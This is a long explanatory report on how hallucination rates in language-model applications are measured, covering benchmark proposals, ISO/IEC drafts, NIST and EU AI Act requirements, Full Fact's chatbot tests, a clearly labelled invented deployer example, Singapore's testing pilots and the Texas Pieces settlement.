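These choices can affect which system looks safer. Without review, system A has the lower expected harm if a serious error counts for less than about 13 minor ones, and system B does if it counts for more. A vendor that could set the weight after seeing the results could therefore determine which system came out ahead. This is a good reason to have someone other than the vendor fix the weights before the test.

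A standard for all fields could hardly assign fixed severity scores to errors. Asgari and colleagues' scale is based on injury, death and psychological trauma, which is little help in grading a missed liability clause. Even within medicine, the severity of a wrong dose depends on the drug and the patient. Doctors are well placed to judge what an error could do, but patients bear the harm and might weigh it differently.

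A standard could instead require testers to define severity levels in advance, state who assigned them and publish the number of errors at each level. Professional bodies could write the definitions for their own fields. Readers who disagreed with the weight given to each level could then apply their own.

A deployer can also set a separate limit for each kind of error, which avoids having to decide how many misspelt names are as bad as one wrong dose. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to several limits by calculating a threshold for each and using the strictest. A hospital could allow minor errors in 2% of cases and serious ones in 0.1%, though it would still have to define "serious" and grade at least 999 cases.

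## Who is writing shared standards, and what do they propose?

Academics, standards bodies, governments and charities have begun writing shared rules or running shared tests for language models. Many name hallucination as a problem, but hardly any explain how to calculate a hallucination rate. The most demanding proposal comes from three academics, who have no power to enforce it.

### The Berkeley proposal

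Norman and colleagues argue that a hallucination benchmark needs to be repeatable, open and "domain-contextualized". Repeatable means that developers can run it themselves as often as they like while building a model. Open means that the questions, code and scores are all public. Domain-contextualized means that experts in the field where people will use the model help create the test.

Elections show why the third condition might matter. US states set most of their own voting rules, so the right answer often depends on where the voter lives. Models have given wrong dates for early voting. When told to list the pages a voter would click through from an official site to find the date, one model made them up. Someone who didn't know election law might never think to test for this.

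The Berkeley researchers' main evidence for involving experts early is their case study of 64 questions. The political practitioner helped write both the questions and the answers. In medicine, the researchers wrote the questions from public material, and the physician only supplied plausible diagnoses. The practitioner then scored better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the physician scored far worse.

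The score behind this result counts factual claims per 100 words and subtracts references to evidence. It also subtracts two kinds of disclaimer, but neither appeared. The two medical scores below use this formula.

| Who answered | Factual claims | References | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political practitioner | 10.71 | 1.54 | 9.18 |
| Model, on politics | 11.60 | 0.57 | 11.03 |
| Physician | 14.93 | 0 | 14.93 |
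| Model, on medicine | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.19 |

The formula doesn't check whether claims are true. A vague answer with several references, even irrelevant ones, scores better than a dense, correct answer with none. Some of the other measures looked for phrases such as "purely fictional" or "according to legend", which make sense for stories but not for questions about voting or joint pain.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must be involved from the start. The study supports this only weakly, because the two fields differed in much more than when the expert joined. Election questions usually have an answer fixed by law, whereas a diagnosis may stay uncertain until test results arrive. People who work in politics often cite rules, while doctors rarely cite sources to patients. Talking to the physician earlier might well have exposed the problem, since he explained it as soon as the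 researchers asked, but better medical questions would not have fixed the formula.

A stronger study would build two question sets in the same field, one with experts involved from the start and one with experts added at the end, and compare how well each predicts errors in real use. For now, the evidence supports the more modest rule that experts should check the scoring method before anyone publishes results from it.

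Experts also commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour, and questions from one field are of little use even in a neighbouring one. The Berkeley researchers reply that this cost is small compared with that of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same questions on every new generation of models. They doubt that a company will pay for this work on its own, because a competitor could use the published questions to improve its models, which is a good argument for sharing the cost. The claim that expert questions are "evergreen" is more doubtful, since voting rules and medical guidelines change, and a published question may lose its value before its answer goes out of date.

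Their 2025 claim that hallucination seemed to be getting worse as models grew is also dated, because the best scores on AA-Omniscience have since risen sharply. Shared tests are needed whatever the trend, because buyers need comparable figures just as much when choosing between two good models as between two bad ones.

### Open or private questions?

Making test questions public lets outsiders find wrong reference answers, repeat a developer's test and help maintain it. Norman and colleagues think developers owe consumers published error rates as a minimum, and compare them to the side effects listed on a medicine label.

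They also want developers to have a good practice set. In 2015 a team from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, claimed a record in an image-recognition contest after submitting 200 versions of its model for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. If 200 equally good models take a test with a standard error of one percentage point, and their errors are independent, the top scorer will on average score about 2.7 points above its true level. The argument is that a good practice set gives a team less reason to use the official test in this way.

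The episode is also a warning for supporters of private tests. Baidu's team could tell from the scores alone which versions did better, without seeing the answers. Keeping the answers secret therefore works only if the organiser also limits the number of attempts.

The Berkeley paper does not address the main objection to openness, which is that published answers can leak into training data. Leakage would be especially damaging for a hallucination test, because the test is meant to show what a model does when it lacks the answer, and this can't be observed if the model has memorised the answers.

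Models with web access can look up published benchmark answers without memorising them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the trial's first five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. This is good for users, but if a benchmark published its answers in the same way, it would soon be measuring whether chatbots could find those answers online.

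When test questions are private, outsiders have to trust the owner's reference answers, and the owner may sell related products or, like Google, build models of its own. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so their privacy depends partly on the developer's promise not to use them.

A partly public benchmark seems better than a fully public or fully private one. The organiser could publish the rules, the code and a large practice set, but score models on private questions built the same way. It could also limit the number of attempts, let an outside auditor check the private answers, and publish old questions as it replaces them. Scale Labs and Artificial Analysis already do parts of this.

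Publishing a test in full may still suit some subjects. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, is releasing the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, which contains about 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated from the UK government's website. It wants anyone to be able to test models with the dataset before a public service adopts them. The facts are already public, and learning the current benefit rules makes a model more useful. But a model that has learnt these pairs might fail when a citizen words the question differently or the rule changes.

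### What ISO and IEC are drafting

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI has five relevant documents, but had published only one by mid-2026. National standards bodies first vote on a proposal. If it passes, a working group writes a draft for the committee to review. A full international standard then goes through a further enquiry before publication. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

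The published document is TS 42119-2, a 34-page overview of AI testing that ISO (2025) released in November. "TS" means technical specification, a step below a full standard. The document explains how to apply 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to match them. The specification covers all kinds of AI. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, says that TS 42119-2 offers no specific guidance on systems that generate text. TS 42119-2 describes a testing process but doesn't provide a way to count hallucinations.

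The project in BSI's notice, TS 42119-8, would fill that gap. It covers systems that take a text prompt and return text, such as chatbots and summarisers, and it lists hallucination among the new risks they bring. According to the proposal, current assessment methods are fragmented, and the new document will lead to results that people can reproduce and compare. However, the proposal describes the document as "qualitative" and "objective-driven", with no quantitative details provided directly, such as a minimum number of prompts.

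Leaving out a minimum number of prompts is defensible because, under the rule of three, the right number depends on how low a rate the tester needs to rule out. A specification could still require every tester to publish the number of prompts, the denominator and a confidence interval. Without such a requirement, one company could follow the specification with 50 prompts and another with 5,000, and a buyer would have little basis for comparing their results.

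Much of the proposal concerns red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail and adapt their prompts as they learn. This is a good way to discover that a chatbot invents legal cases under pressure, but it can't measure how often the chatbot does so for ordinary users, because the red team chose its prompts to cause trouble. The proposal sensibly treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, but a reader would need to know which of them produced a given percentage.

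TS 42119-8 may also leave "hallucination" undefined. The proposal takes its generative AI terms from an amendment to the main AI terminology standard, and the 2025 draft of that amendment had no entry for the word. TS 42119-8 can add its own definition, since definitions are within its scope. If it doesn't, two testers could follow the specification and still disagree about whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination.

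News coverage can make the project sound newer and closer to completion than it is. After the committee's plenary in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, SmartCitiesWorld reported that Singapore had put forward the first international standard of its kind and that the meeting, with more than 35 national bodies, had discussed it. Voting on the proposal had in fact closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025. By mid-2026 ISO recorded that the working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at the stage before committee review. (Singapore also has its own guidance for testing applications, on which the project builds.)

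An agreed formula is most likely to appear in ISO/IEC 23282, a planned standard on evaluating systems that process language. According to BSI's notice, 23282 extensively covers quality assessment for such systems, including text generators, and TS 42119-8 should refer to it for requirements instead of repeating them. When the notice appeared in 2025, 23282 was still an approved work item, a project without a finished text. The notice doesn't specify whether 23282 will define hallucination or set a limit. If it does neither, TS 42119-8 will lack both as well.

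ISO/IEC 25590, on the output quality of generative AI applications, was at the same stage in 2025. An outline from the Bureau of Indian Standards, *Guidance for Output Data Quality of Generative AI Application*, appears to belong to this project. It lists "contextual hallucination" among some sixteen considerations, but explains it as something that highlights models' limits in "truly understanding context", which is too vague to grade an answer against.

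Other entries in the outline are more usable. A summary is "consistent" if it contains only statements that follow from the source, which is close to what researchers call faithfulness. Confusingly, the outline has a separate entry for "faithfulness" that includes tone and style. It also lists perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word and so is a weak guide to whether a statement is true. The outline names a GPT model as the grader for several qualities but doesn't address how often that grader is wrong, and it sets no limits. It is early work, and the committee may have rewritten it since. The accompanying BIS form lists targets, set before work began, of a draft international standard by the end of July 2026 and publication that December.

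The last of the five, ISO/IEC 26200, is a proposed standard for language models in general. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, it would cover test methods, performance criteria, ethics, security, bias and advice for individual industries. The scope doesn't mention hallucination, and it excludes proprietary models, which would rule out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistants that most people use. Voting closed on 9 December 2025, and the listing shows no later stage. If the proposal passed with that exclusion, the standard would do little to help a hospital or law firm choose between commercial assistants.

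### What public authorities ask for

The US and the EU both address false output, but neither has set an acceptable rate for it. NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary guide from 2024, calls the problem "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. Researchers already use the word in two nearly opposite ways, and NIST adds a third. Its definition covers any confident falsehood, whether the model would repeat it or give a different answer on the next attempt.

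The profile suggests actions such as verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch, and warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. It doesn't specify what share of citations a tester should check or how many errors are acceptable. NIST's newer statistical guidance helps testers calculate the uncertainty of a result, but they still have to decide what to count.

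The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it hallucinates. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which suggests that suitable ones didn't yet exist.

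Providers have considerable freedom in choosing which metric to report. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 15. Its accuracy is 80% of all questions or 94% of the questions it attempted, and a provider could defend either figure. Neither figure measures how serious the five errors were.

The EU has also postponed these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives standards bodies more time to agree on a metric, but until the duties apply, buyers will have to ask for accuracy figures themselves.

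### Independent tests

In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact promised a public benchmark that others could audit. It has now published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact-checkers designed the test from the start, and Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the responses by hand. An appendix contains the questions, the reference answers and the full analysis, which meets the Berkeley demand for openness.

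The five criteria are factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Avoiding hallucination is part of factuality, while communicating uncertainty comes under transparency. Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

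TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. DeepSeek's answer on 15 September still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210, which wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

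Daily repetition is the best feature of the design, because a single run could have given unusually good or bad results. But it can't make up for having only 22 questions. If a chatbot always got the same two wrong, its error rate would be 9%, but the 95% interval for its error rate on similar questions would run from about 3% to 28%, and ten more weeks of the same questions would hardly narrow it. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistake chatbots make than of how often they make them. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and will probably need new questions for them, because the answers to these are now public.

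MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of computing speed, has more experience running shared benchmarks. Its AILuminate test, launched in 2024, combines public practice prompts with private prompts, much like the compromise described above. It grades how models respond to twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation and specialist advice, so a model could do well on it and still invent references. This makes it more useful as an example of how to organise a shared test than as a measure of factuality.

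### What each effort covers

| Document or project | Stage | Treatment of hallucination | Metric or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley proposal | Academic paper, 2025 | Defines it | Tries twelve measures, sets no limit |
| TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | No specific guidance for text generators | Describes a process |
| TS 42119-8 | Working draft, mid-2026 | Names it as a risk | Process only, with no minimum number of prompts |
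| ISO/IEC 23282 | Approved work item in 2025 | Not mentioned in BSI's notice | Evaluation methods, so metrics are likely |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Approved work item in 2025 | Early outline describes it vaguely | Outline lists measures but no limits |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Vote closed December 2025 | Not mentioned in the scope | Promises criteria, but excludes proprietary models |
| NIST profile | Published 2024, voluntary | Defines it as confabulation | Suggests actions, sets no limit |
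| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Covers accuracy in general | Provider chooses and declares a metric |
| Full Fact | First report published 2026 | Part of its factuality criterion | Human marking on five criteria |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | Launched 2024 | Outside its scope | Safety grades |

The largest gap is that none of these efforts requires testers to say whether a rate covers all questions, attempted questions or individual claims, although that choice alone can reverse a ranking. There is also no agreed way to treat abstentions. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics would provide one, but none of the ISO/IEC projects has visibly adopted them. None of the documents explains how to correct for a grader's mistakes or how to report severe errors separately from trivial ones.

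Standards bodies could close most of these gaps by requiring testers to disclose their choices, without agreeing on an acceptable rate. They have reason to hurry because, under the European timetable, each provider of a high-risk system will have to choose its own metric if 23282 or a similar document doesn't specify one by December 2027.

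## How could deployers adopt a common standard?

A deployer that wants to publish a hallucination rate has to measure its own, because no standard yet prescribes a method and the developer's score covers only the model. Customers use an application that combines the model with the deployer's instructions, documents, filters and links to other software, any of which can raise or lower the rate.

### Testing a model and testing an application

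Suppose an assistant searches a company's documents before it answers. It makes a false statement in 2% of its answers when it finds the right page and in 30% when it doesn't. If the search finds the right page for 90% of questions, the application's rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

A developer's test that always supplied the right page would have given an error rate of 2%. The deployer might also learn that improving the search would help more than improving the model. Raising the search's success rate to 95% would lower the total error rate to 3.4%, while halving the model's error rate on the right page would lower it to 3.9%.

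The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends two kinds of test. Output testing checks the application's responses without examining how it produced them. Component testing checks individual parts, such as the search or the filters. Component testing is worthwhile even when the outputs look good, because a model can answer correctly from memory after the search has returned an irrelevant document, and may get the next question wrong.

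The deployer's instructions can also change what counts as a good answer. In one of IMDA's examples, a shop's chatbot should explain the refund policy for a television but decline to discuss whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes. On a developer's test of general knowledge, a refusal like that would count as a failure to answer.

According to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report by IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, applications have more potential points of failure than models, and the tolerable error rate depends on the use. Deployers can use the developer's score to shortlist models, but not to predict how often their own customers will receive false answers.

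### One deployer's procedure

Imagine an online electronics shop whose assistant answers questions about orders, returns and products. The shop, and every number in this example, is invented.

The shop first defines a hallucination as any false statement, or any statement about prices, refunds, delivery or legal rights that no current company document supports. If the assistant repeats an old returns policy because nobody deleted the page, the answer counts because it misleads the customer, but the shop records the cause as an outdated document. A wrong answer that begins with "probably" also counts.

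The shop then draws 2,000 of September's 60,000 logged requests at random, with at most one from any conversation. It keeps the earlier messages in each conversation so that graders can see the context, and removes names and addresses. Before launch, when there is no log, the shop could use old questions to its human staff instead. The assistant answered 1,700 of the 2,000 requests and passed the other 300 to staff, so its coverage was 85%.

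An automatic grader marks all 1,700 answers against the shop's documents and flags 100. Experienced service staff read all 100 and confirm 60 hallucinations. They also read a random 400 of the 1,600 answers that the grader cleared, and find 4 more. Since they read a quarter of the cleared answers, the grader probably missed about 16 in total. The estimate is 60 + 16 = 76 hallucinations, or 3.8% of requests.

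Because the staff check both groups, they don't have to assume that the grader is as accurate on these answers as it was on an earlier set. This also takes less time than reading everything. Two people mark each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. The staff also read 50 of the 300 requests that the assistant passed on, to see whether it was too cautious. Marking 550 replies twice, at three minutes a reading, takes 55 hours.

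The shop also gives each answer a confidence score based on how well several sampled answers agree. Bouchard and Chauhan doubt that reviewing a random sample is enough in high-risk uses, and suggest using such scores to pick out doubtful answers for people to review.

Staff sort the hallucinations by severity, using definitions the shop wrote beforehand. A minor one is unlikely to affect what the customer does. A moderate one could waste the customer's time or a small sum of money. A serious one could cost the customer more than £20 or affect safety, as wrong advice on charging a battery could. The shop also set a limit in advance, allowing serious hallucinations in at most 0.2% of requests.

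### A sample report

The shop's one-page report might look like this.

**Invented example: all figures are fictional**

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service assistant, release 4.2, with the versions of the model, instructions and documents in use in September 2026 |
| Sample | 2,000 of 60,000 requests, drawn at random, at most one per conversation |
| Definition | A false statement, or one about prices, refunds, delivery or legal rights that no current company document supports |
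| Hallucination rate | 3.8% of all requests (95% interval about 3% to 5%); 4.5% of answers given (about 3% to 6%) |
| Coverage | 85%; staff judged 15 of the 50 abstentions they read to be unnecessary |
| Grader | Caught about 79% of hallucinations (roughly 60% to 90%) and cleared 97.5% of sound answers, judged against 500 answers marked by staff |
| Calibration | 1,200 answers with average confidence of 99%: 98% sound. 350 answers at 95%: 92% sound. 150 answers at 90%: 84% sound. Calibration error about 2 percentage points |
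| Severity, as a share of all requests | Minor 2.3%, moderate 1.0%, serious 0.5% (interval for serious about 0.3% to 1.5%) |
| Rate by topic | Orders and delivery 1.7% of 1,200 requests; returns 7.2% of 500; product advice 6.7% of 300 |
| Limit set before the test | Serious hallucinations in no more than 0.2% of requests: not met |
| Not covered | Requests in languages other than English; mistakes by the staff who marked the answers |
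| Next test | Before any change to the model, instructions, search or documents, and in December at the latest |

The severity figures are the weakest part, because a single answer accounts for 4 of the estimated 10 serious hallucinations. Staff found seven, and the one among the 400 answers that the grader had cleared counts as four. Even so, the lower end of the interval is above the shop's limit, so the shop has to act, perhaps by replacing generated answers about refunds with text that staff have approved.

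The shop could also use the confidence scores to pass the 150 least confident answers to staff, which would reduce coverage to 77.5% and the hallucination rate to about 2.6% of requests. Over a month, staff would handle about 4,500 more requests and customers would receive about 720 fewer hallucinations. Whether avoiding one hallucination is worth about six extra handovers depends on how serious those hallucinations are, which the shop can check in its marked answers.

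After a change, the shop could run 300 fixed questions through the old and new versions and compare the results question by question. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model or new instructions, and using a smaller selection for scheduled reviews. Fixed questions become less like what customers ask, so the shop would also need a fresh sample of requests every few months. With two samples of this size, the shop couldn't reliably detect a difference in rates of less than about 1.5 percentage points, so a smaller improvement from one quarter to the next could be due to chance.

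### Singapore's trials

Singapore has tried much of this procedure on real applications. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the applications tested included a customer-service chatbot, a bank's internal chatbot, a health adviser, a tool that summarises medical reports, and an assistant for money-laundering investigators.

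One participant was Changi Airport, whose AskMax chatbot answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The testing firm Prism Eval attacked the chatbot with prompts, used a model to score how misleading or unsafe the replies were, and had its software keep rewriting the prompts based on those scores. The six priorities included misinformation, hate, illegal activity and physical harm. Like other red teaming, this can show whether someone could deliberately elicit misleading or unsafe replies, but not how often ordinary travellers get wrong information, such as the wrong terminal.

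In a separate exercise with IMDA, the testing firm Resaro examined a search assistant at Singapore Airlines, using several automatic measures and review by subject experts. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* argues that outside testers can spot risks a company has overlooked. This is plausible, but Resaro has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells such tests.

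Participants struggled to automate testing. Singapore EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. IMDA also warns that real test data may be incomplete, inconsistent or badly structured. CREX, a startup that estimates hotels' carbon emissions, took part in a different programme and had difficulty knowing where to begin. It examined how its software processed invoices and electricity bills, and concluded that its main risk was a wrong emissions figure.

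The Starter Kit, whose first full version appeared in January 2026, draws on this experience. It covers hallucination and four other risks, and tells deployers to identify their risks and set a passing mark before testing, so that they can't change the mark to suit the results. IMDA rejects a universal passing mark because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It suggests comparing an application with the people who previously did the work, with similar applications or with its own earlier version.

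Some of the advice on grading would suit any common standard. Testers can calculate both the share of claims in a long answer that are accurate and the share of the necessary information that the answer includes. An answer about refunds might be entirely accurate but omit that the customer pays for postage. IMDA points out that a summary that copies the source word for word would get full marks on both measures, so testers may also want to measure length.

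The Starter Kit is weaker on sample size. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to expose common faults, but even 200 answers without an error would exclude only error rates above about 1.5%, by the rule of three. A footnote wrongly states that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

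### Certification and insurance

A deployer might prefer to buy a product that someone else has checked. The best-known scheme to mention hallucination is probably AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup. Vendors go through quarterly adversarial tests, and BSI audits their policies and controls. Fortune (2025) reports that Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, expects products that pass to get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

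ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, was an early customer of AIUC. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* describes 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories that helped the company's agents qualify for insurance. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers hallucinations that cause financial loss, as well as data leaks and unauthorised advice.

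A buyer can't work out a hallucination rate from the number of tests alone. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.7% in that category. A buyer would also need to know how many tests concerned hallucination, how many the product failed, and whether the prompts resembled real requests, which adversarial prompts usually don't. The certificate covers the vendor's product as tested, and a deployer changes that product by adding its own documents and instructions.

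Everyone involved has a commercial interest. AIUC benefits when more vendors seek certification, auditors charge for their work, and vendors want a certificate that helps them sell. Insurance partly corrects for this, because an insurer that covers unreliable products will lose money on claims. How well this works depends on who bears the losses and what the policy excludes. Over time, claims could also provide evidence of what errors cost in practice, which hallucination research badly lacks. Claims would still miss most hallucinations, because few customers who receive a wrong answer will lose enough money to claim or be able to prove why they lost it.

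### The Pieces settlement

The state of Texas intervened over a company's claimed hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and its marketing claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data in real time. On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement with the company. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

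The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written undertaking that a Texas court has to approve. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) quotes its main terms. If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must disclose "the meaning or definition of such metric" and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about harmful uses or misuses of its products. The state imposed no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) puts the maximum under the relevant law at $10,000 per violation.

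Pieces denied any violation. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can end it after one. The press release contains no count of errors, so readers can't judge from it who was right about the rate.

Under the rule of three, a company needs to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations before it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it finds one, the requirement rises to about 474,000. Pieces had produced enough outputs, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions more than 5.4 million summaries. But checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000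 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's full-time work.

An automatic grader could screen the outputs, with doctors reviewing only those it flagged. But a grader that caught 80% of severe errors would have to check about 375,000 outputs to support the same claim, and the company would need good evidence for the 80% figure. Severe errors are so rare at this rate that collecting enough of them to test the grader would require a separate project.

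The claim as quoted also lacks a unit. If the unit were sentences and a summary had 20 of them, one severe error per 100,000 could mean one in every 5,000 summaries. The requirement to disclose the definition and method would let a hospital find out what Pieces had counted, who had checked it and how "severe" differed from "critical", the other category in its advertising.

### What stands in the way

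The electronics shop could manage 55 hours of staff time, but a hospital or law firm would need doctors or lawyers to check answers, and their time costs far more. Deployers can reduce the cost by checking mainly the answers that a grader flags, as the shop did, but someone still has to find out what the grader misses. Small organisations may have to rely on a vendor's test plus a few dozen local checks, which will reveal little beyond gross failures.

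Privacy is a manageable problem. Logs of real requests contain addresses, complaints and medical details, so a deployer often can't publish them or send them to an outside grader. It can still grade the logs internally, publish the counts, and let an auditor inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement. IMDA suggests generating artificial test data from a small set of real examples when good data are scarce. Artificial questions are fine for comparing two versions of an application, but a rate measured on them may be far from the rate customers experience.

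A more stubborn problem is that a shop publishing an error rate of 3.8% may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's assistant is worse. The Texas terms don't fully solve this, because they require a company to explain a metric only if it advertises one. A cautious lawyer might conclude that never publishing a rate is safest.

Comparing two companies' rates can be misleading even when both are accurate, because companies receive different questions. In the invented report, returns make up a quarter of requests. After Christmas they might make up 45%, with orders at 40% and product advice at 15%. Even if the assistant's rate for each topic stayed the same, its overall rate would rise from 3.8% to 4.9%. A common report format should therefore require the rate for each topic, so that readers can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix. The recalculated rates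 are comparable only if companies use similar topics and the questions within each are about equally difficult.

### What could persuade deployers

Deployers could probably adopt a common standard most quickly through procurement, since this needs no new law. A hospital group or government department could refuse to buy an assistant without a report like the shop's, and could insist on a contract that lets it run its own test and requires the vendor to tell it about changes to the model. Smaller buyers would benefit too, because once a vendor has produced the report for a large buyer, it can give it to everyone. But a vendor can only report on its standard product, so buyers would still have to test the applications they build with it.

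Disclosure rules cover companies whose customers have less bargaining power. The EU's duty to declare accuracy metrics will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027, but probably not to most customer-service assistants. In the US, consumer law already covers exaggerated claims. Law360 cites guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that a claim may be deceptive if it lacks scientific support or holds only under certain conditions. A company that advertises a rate measured on easy questions, without saying so, could be making the second kind of claim.

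The same guidance warns companies that they can't simply blame the developer when something goes wrong. This liability gives deployers a reason to test their own applications and insurers a reason to ask for the results. It could also discourage testing if companies fear that a record of known errors will be used against them in court. Regulators could reduce that fear by treating documented tests as evidence of reasonable care if the company acted on the results.

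Audits support all of these levers, because without them a buyer, regulator or insurer has to trust the deployer's own marking. An auditor could check whether the shop's staff had been lenient by re-marking 100 of the 500 answers, including some the staff had judged sound, rather than repeating the whole test.

### A shared core and a local test

As a compromise, every deployer could run one common test and another that it designs for itself. IMDA's Starter Kit takes this approach, listing public "core benchmarks" for common situations and recommending custom tests for everything else. As of January 2026, its core tests for hallucination were still in development. They cover Singapore's law and facts about Singapore and the ASEAN countries of South-East Asia.

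Those subjects would suit a public information service or a legal assistant, but they would be nearly useless for the electronics shop, whose assistant ought to decline questions about Singapore's history. A core test for customer service would need to cover customer service tasks. A standards body could, for example, write the policies of a fictional shop, including some out-of-date pages and a few gaps, and 500 questions about them. Each vendor would load the documents into its own application and run the questions through it. This would test the search, the instructions and the model together, on material that no model had memorised, provided the standards body kept the questions private and replaced the documents regularly.

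The shared core test would let buyers compare products fairly, while the local test would estimate the hallucination rate that a deployer's own customers face, so neither can replace the other. A vendor could tune its product to the fictional shop, and a deployer could write itself an easy local test. But if a product did very well on the core test and poorly on the local one, the deployer would have reason to check its own documents and instructions before blaming the vendor. IMDA hopes that standardised tests will eventually make public rankings of applications possible. For hallucination, these rankings should use only the core results, because local rates depend too heavily on what each company's customers ask.

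There is very little evidence that any of this lowers error rates in use. The closest example in the Starter Kit is GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments. Its developers compared summaries with reference texts and had people check them. As a result, they added highlighting for passages with weak support in the judgment and for names that don't appear in it. These changes may help lawyers catch errors, but IMDA doesn't report error rates from before and after. The wide differences between Asgari and colleagues' set-ups suggest that measurement can help developers choose a better design, but those tests used mock consultations.

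A group of deployers could collect the missing evidence without much difficulty by measuring their rates, adopting the procedure at different times and measuring again, using the same definition and graders who don't know which period an answer comes from. A single deployer with samples like the shop's could probably detect a fall from 3.8% to 2%, but probably not a fall to 3%. Twenty deployers that pooled their results could detect much smaller improvements and find out whether the remaining errors were the serious ones.
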